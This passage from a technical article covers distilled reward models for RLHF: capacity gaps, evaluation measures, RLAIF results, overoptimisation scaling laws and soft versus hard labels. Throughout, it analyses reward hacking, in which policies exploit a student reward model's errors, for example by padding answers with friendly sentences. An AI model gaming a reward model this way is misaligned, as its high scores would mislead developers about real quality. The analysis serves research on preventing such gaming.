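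The student beat joint training by 3 to 4 points with both base models. Su and colleagues also report that it can surpass its teachers, but on average it did so only with the DeepSeek model. The criteria may explain that result, because the evaluation prompt omitted them and so gave the specialists less guidance than they had during distillation. On a smaller set of 12 subsets, the student scored 79.5 and the specialists 79.1. Without the criteria, the student would have scored about 77.8, and its lead over joint training would have been roughly halved, to 1.6 points.

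Matching pair probabilities gives the student one number per pair, whereas RM-OPD gives it a signal for every token of its reasoning. RM-OPD needs the teachers' token probabilities and, in this implementation, a shared vocabulary. Its student reasons before giving a verdict, so it doesn't learn a graded preference such as 0.73. The student is also slow, averaging about 4,400 tokens per judgement, while a reward model scores a finished response in a single pass. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the student copies its teachers' confident mistakes, as any distilled student may.

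The student's own samples improve coverage of the judgements it writes, but the response pairs it judges stay fixed throughout training. If a policy began to write padded answers, this student could become stale, just as a reward model can.

### What a small student can't represent

The bound in *Beyond RLHF* assumes that the student can match any teacher. This is plausible when the teacher is a shallow network on top of a language model and the student is a whole language model. A small scorer may be unable to match a much larger teacher, however many pairs it trains on.

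Suppose the teacher can check proofs and gives the correct proof in each pair a probability of 0.95, but the student can't tell which one is correct. With no other cue, the student minimizes its loss by predicting 0.5 for every pair, which leaves a divergence of 0.49. Now suppose the correct proof is the longer one in 60% of the pairs. The student lowers its loss by giving the longer proof a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so it learns a preference for length that the teacher doesn't have. In the example with facts and words, better pairs would remove the length cue. Here, more pairs of the same kind would reinforce it, and balancing the lengths would only return the student's predictions to 0.5.

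A stronger teacher can make matters worse. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this for language models that learn a teacher's next-token probabilities. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and measured each model's cross-entropy on real text. Their formula for the student's loss has the form

L_S = L_T + m · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^κ,

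where L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters in the brackets and the exponent κ are fitted constants. The factor m increases as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At first, the lower L_T outweighs this. Beyond a certain point it no longer does, and the student gets worse, an effect known as the capacity gap.

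Poor calibration could explain why the deepest image classifiers in Menon and colleagues' experiment weren't the best teachers. That explanation is less likely here, because these teachers kept improving on cross-entropy, which penalises bad probabilities. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through L_T. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues treat a linear relation between the two sizes as a special case that holds when developers train every teacher with the most efficient balance of size and data.

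They also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training on text only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only while the student's data or compute is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training matches or beats distillation. A developer who would train a teacher just to distil one student would do better to train the student directly.

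This last result transfers poorly to reward models. Text for training language models is plentiful, but human preference labels are expensive, so few developers have enough of them for direct training to match distillation. Many also already have a suitable teacher. The capacity gap may transfer better, since a small scorer can also fail to reproduce a teacher's finer distinctions. However, a single probability per pair is much less to imitate than a distribution over a whole vocabulary.

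The available results for reward models neither confirm nor rule out a capacity gap. Lee and colleagues trained an extra-small reward model on labels from a large PaLM 2 model, and another of the same size on labels from an extra-small one. People preferred the resulting policy to the supervised starting model in 71% of comparisons with the large teacher and 68% with the extra-small one, so the larger teacher helped a little, if at all. In *RM-Distiller*, a 3-billion-parameter student did slightly better with Qwen3-14B as its teacher than with GPT-4o, but the two teachers may also have used the scoring scale differently.

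A developer can tell whether size or coverage is the problem by measuring the student's divergence from the teacher on both the training pairs and pairs of the current policy's responses. If divergence stays high on the training pairs after long training, the student is probably too small, or the teacher's labels are inconsistent. If it is low on the training pairs but high on the policy's responses, the student needs new training pairs.

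## How distilled reward models perform when policies are trained on them

A student that closely matches its teacher can still produce a poor policy, because the teacher may be wrong and because training pushes the policy toward responses that the student overrates. Developers judge students by their agreement with the teacher, their accuracy on human labels, their calibration, and the quality of the responses they select and of the policies trained on their scores.

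### What each measure leaves out

Measuring a student's agreement with its teacher requires no human labels, but it can't reveal mistakes the student has copied, and it penalizes a student that improves on its teacher. Lee and colleagues used Google's extra-small PaLM 2 model as a judge, and it agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs of summaries. A student trained on the judge's labels picked the summary people preferred in 66.4% of held-out pairs. These figures come from different samples, but the judge's sample should have been easier because it contained only pairs with confident human labels. The student may have averaged out some of the judge's noise.

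Accuracy on human labels has a ceiling below 100% when people disagree. If 73% of people prefer one response, a perfect student agrees with only 73% of individual votes. Accuracy also depends only on the ranking, so a student that scores a good response 0.01 above a bad one has the same accuracy as a student that scores it 3 above.

The size of those gaps matters in policy training, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove. They study reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores across the responses that the policy writes to a prompt. When it is low, the policy's gradient is small and stays small. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

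(reward variance)^(−1/3),

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one.

If a student separates terrible answers from decent ones but gives all the decent ones nearly the same score, a policy that writes only decent answers has little to learn from. Multiplying all the scores by a constant wouldn't solve this, since developers commonly normalise rewards before training. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the student, so a student that works well for one policy may train another slowly.

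Calibration on a test set doesn't guarantee calibration on other responses. A student may give accurate probabilities for ordinary pairs but be far too confident about pairs that include the unusual responses a policy later learns to write.

In best-of-n selection, the starting policy generates n responses and the student selects the one with the highest score. This tests the student among its highest scores, where its errors matter most. The selection doesn't depend on the score scale, however, and it can't test the student on responses that the starting policy hardly ever generates. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

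The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the policy's responses. This test takes the most compute and human effort, and its result depends on the starting policy, the training algorithm and when training stops. It can also miss gradual changes. Lambert warns that too much RLHF can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking.

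### Policies trained on AI labels

The 2023 RLAIF experiments provide an early comparison of reward model accuracy with policy quality. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on human labels or on soft labels from a large PaLM 2 judge, then trained a policy on each reward model. All the reward models and policies were extra-small PaLM 2 models. In the table, policy quality is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the policy to its starting model or, for harmlessness, the percentage of responses they rated harmless.

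| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy quality, human labels | Policy quality, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3 | 74.2 | 73 | 71 |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0 | 67.8 | 64 | 63 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1 | 69.7 | 76 | 88 |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, but the policies trained on them did about as well on two tasks and better on harmlessness. In direct comparisons with the human-label policy, the AI-label policy won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from an even split. The human-label reward models were more accurate partly because the test labels came from the same source as their training labels.

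The results provide little evidence about overoptimisation. Lee and colleagues chose four checkpoints with high rewards from each training run, then used a language model's judgements and manual inspection to select the best one. This would tend to exclude checkpoints that had got worse late in training. They also removed stray full stops and spaces that the trained policies often added to their summaries, possibly because these raised the reward model's scores.

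Student accuracy was an even worse guide to policy quality in a comparison of two prompts for the same judge. Labels from a basic prompt agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning agreed 78.0% of the time. But the student trained on the basic prompt's labels was more accurate, at 77.9% versus 74.2%. After policy training, people preferred the policy from the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after a correction for length, so only label accuracy predicted the better policy. This was just one pair of policies, though, and it doesn't show that softer labels help, since the labels given after reasoning were probably closer to 0 or 1.

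Lee and colleagues also tried training a policy without a student. The judge rated each summary from 1 to 10, and they used the average rating, weighted by the judge's token probabilities and then rescaled, as the reward. If the judge gave 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the rating before rescaling would be 7.5. The judge was an extra-small PaLM 2 model, the same size as both the student and the judge that had labelled the student's data.

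People preferred the policy trained directly on the judge's ratings to the one trained on the student in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after correcting for length. The directly trained policy beat the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained on the student. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation lost some of the judge's information and that the student became stale as the policy changed. However, the judge rated single summaries for direct training but compared pairs to train the student, which may account for some of the difference. Distillation could save little compute here because the judge and student were the same size.

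### A large reward model as the source of truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the teacher and treated its scores as the truth, which removed the uncertainty about human preferences. The teacher labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train students with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each student, using either best-of-n selection or PPO, and scored the results with the teacher.

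Gao and colleagues used hard labels, always marking the response with the higher teacher score as the winner. They had also tried drawing the winner at random from the teacher's preference probabilities, but this gave noisier results. They used soft labels only after the experiments, to rescale the students' scores for comparison. The work is therefore a clean test of distillation from a teacher, but not through soft labels.

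The student's score generally kept rising with more optimisation, while the teacher's score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in the teacher's score. For best-of-n, the results followed

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning they followed

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A larger α increases the early gains, and a larger β makes them fade sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or n ≈ 1,400. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

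Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger students were safer to optimise against. In reinforcement learning, they helped mainly by allowing more optimisation before the true score fell. A single α fitted students of every size, while β decreased with student size. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak true score from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

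More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, students of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved the students, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. The results also gave weak evidence that students with equal held-out cross-entropy are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data. If so, a developer could use this loss to compare students before training any policy.

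Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same student score, so we can't use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise.

These results don't account for the teacher's own errors. With a real teacher, human approval could start to fall while the teacher's score was still rising.

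### How optimisation finds the student's errors

Suppose a student ranks responses exactly as its teacher does, except that it gives very high scores to 1% of the starting policy's responses, all of them bad. Just over 98% of random pairs contain none of these responses, so the student agrees with the teacher on at least 98% of pairs. But best-of-n using the student's scores selects one of these bad responses whenever the n candidates include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

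| n | KL divergence | Chance of selecting a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

Average agreement between student and teacher weights each response by how often it appears in the test data, while optimisation gives more weight to the responses the student scores highest. If bad responses with high student scores make up 1% of the reference policy's samples, a policy could move entirely onto them at a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6.

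Random errors alone wouldn't make the true score fall. Suppose the student's score is the teacher's score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the teacher's scores have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, each extra point of student score adds 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points of teacher score on average. The gain is smaller than it appears, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to errors on responses unlike the training data.

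### Later work on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation also occurs when the language model itself serves as the reward model, as in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, which is a particular concern for small students. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes overoptimisation as persisting across RLHF, DPO and selection among finished responses.

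Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of periodically training a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers the total distance d in k equal rounds, the final true score rises by βd log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a simulation with a reward model as ground truth. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy in each round was most robust, although it left less room for optimisation. Periodic redistillation may therefore have limited benefits too.

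Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter teacher and students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested each student on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For M comparisons, the highest true gain closely followed

a + b√(log M),

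where a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest student, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, and the difference wasn't significant.

The theory also gives a rule for how far to optimise. If each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the KL divergence should grow in proportion to log M, where M is the amount of data. Doubling the data would then justify an increase of only about log 2 ≈ 0.7. The independence assumption is strong, because a real reward model can learn from one response about similar ones. The experiments used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of the same responses that imitates KL-penalised training, so they didn't test policy training itself.

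### Whether soft labels reduce overoptimisation

Hard labels push score differences apart without limit. Soft labels keep scores smaller, but this alone doesn't reduce overoptimisation. Halving every score leaves best-of-n selection unchanged, and in reinforcement learning it is equivalent to doubling the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

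Soft labels could help by changing the relative sizes of the score differences. Suppose a teacher prefers a response with one extra correct fact with probability 0.95, and a response with one extra friendly sentence with probability 0.55. With soft labels, the student learns that the fact is worth 2.94 points and the sentence 0.20. If hard labels record only the teacher's choices, and the data contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the student learns that the fact and the sentence are worth the same. A policy could then make up for a missing fact with one friendly sentence and score higher with two, whereas it would need 15 to do so with the soft-label student.

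That would delay overoptimisation but not prevent it, because a policy that wrote 15 friendly sentences would still exploit the student. Soft labels also can't correct errors that never appear in the training pairs. The student that counted words instead of facts matched every soft label exactly and still scored the padded answer highest.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* gives a clearer example of harm from hard labels. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the best response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response wins that single vote with probability 0.27. If it does, the hard-label loss drives its score infinitely far above the best response's, and the policy learns to choose it. A soft label of 0.73 for the best response would set the difference at the correct value of 1. However, a hard label from an accurate teacher would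 also favour the best response, so this example supports soft labels over single votes, but not over the teacher's hard labels.

The experimental evidence is indirect. In *Constitutional AI*, clamping the labels made the trained policies less extreme, but the clamped labels were almost constant. *Iterative Data Smoothing* reports better results than standard training, but it doesn't use a teacher.

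Aouad and colleagues varied how they made hard labels from the teacher's scores. In one setting the response with the higher teacher score always won, and in another they picked the winner at random according to the teacher's probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same curve fitted both, though slightly less well with the random labels.

In the theoretical model, soft labels could bring only limited benefit. The upper bound on the true gain depends on M, the number of responses the data compares, whatever kind of label the data uses. For very large M, hard labels can already come within a factor of √2 of the bound, so even perfect soft labels could raise the gain by at most about 41%.

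Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's probabilities themselves, though both had the teacher scores needed to do so. Training a second student on soft labels for the same pairs, then comparing the teacher's scores at equal KL divergence, would test directly whether soft labels reduce overoptimisation.
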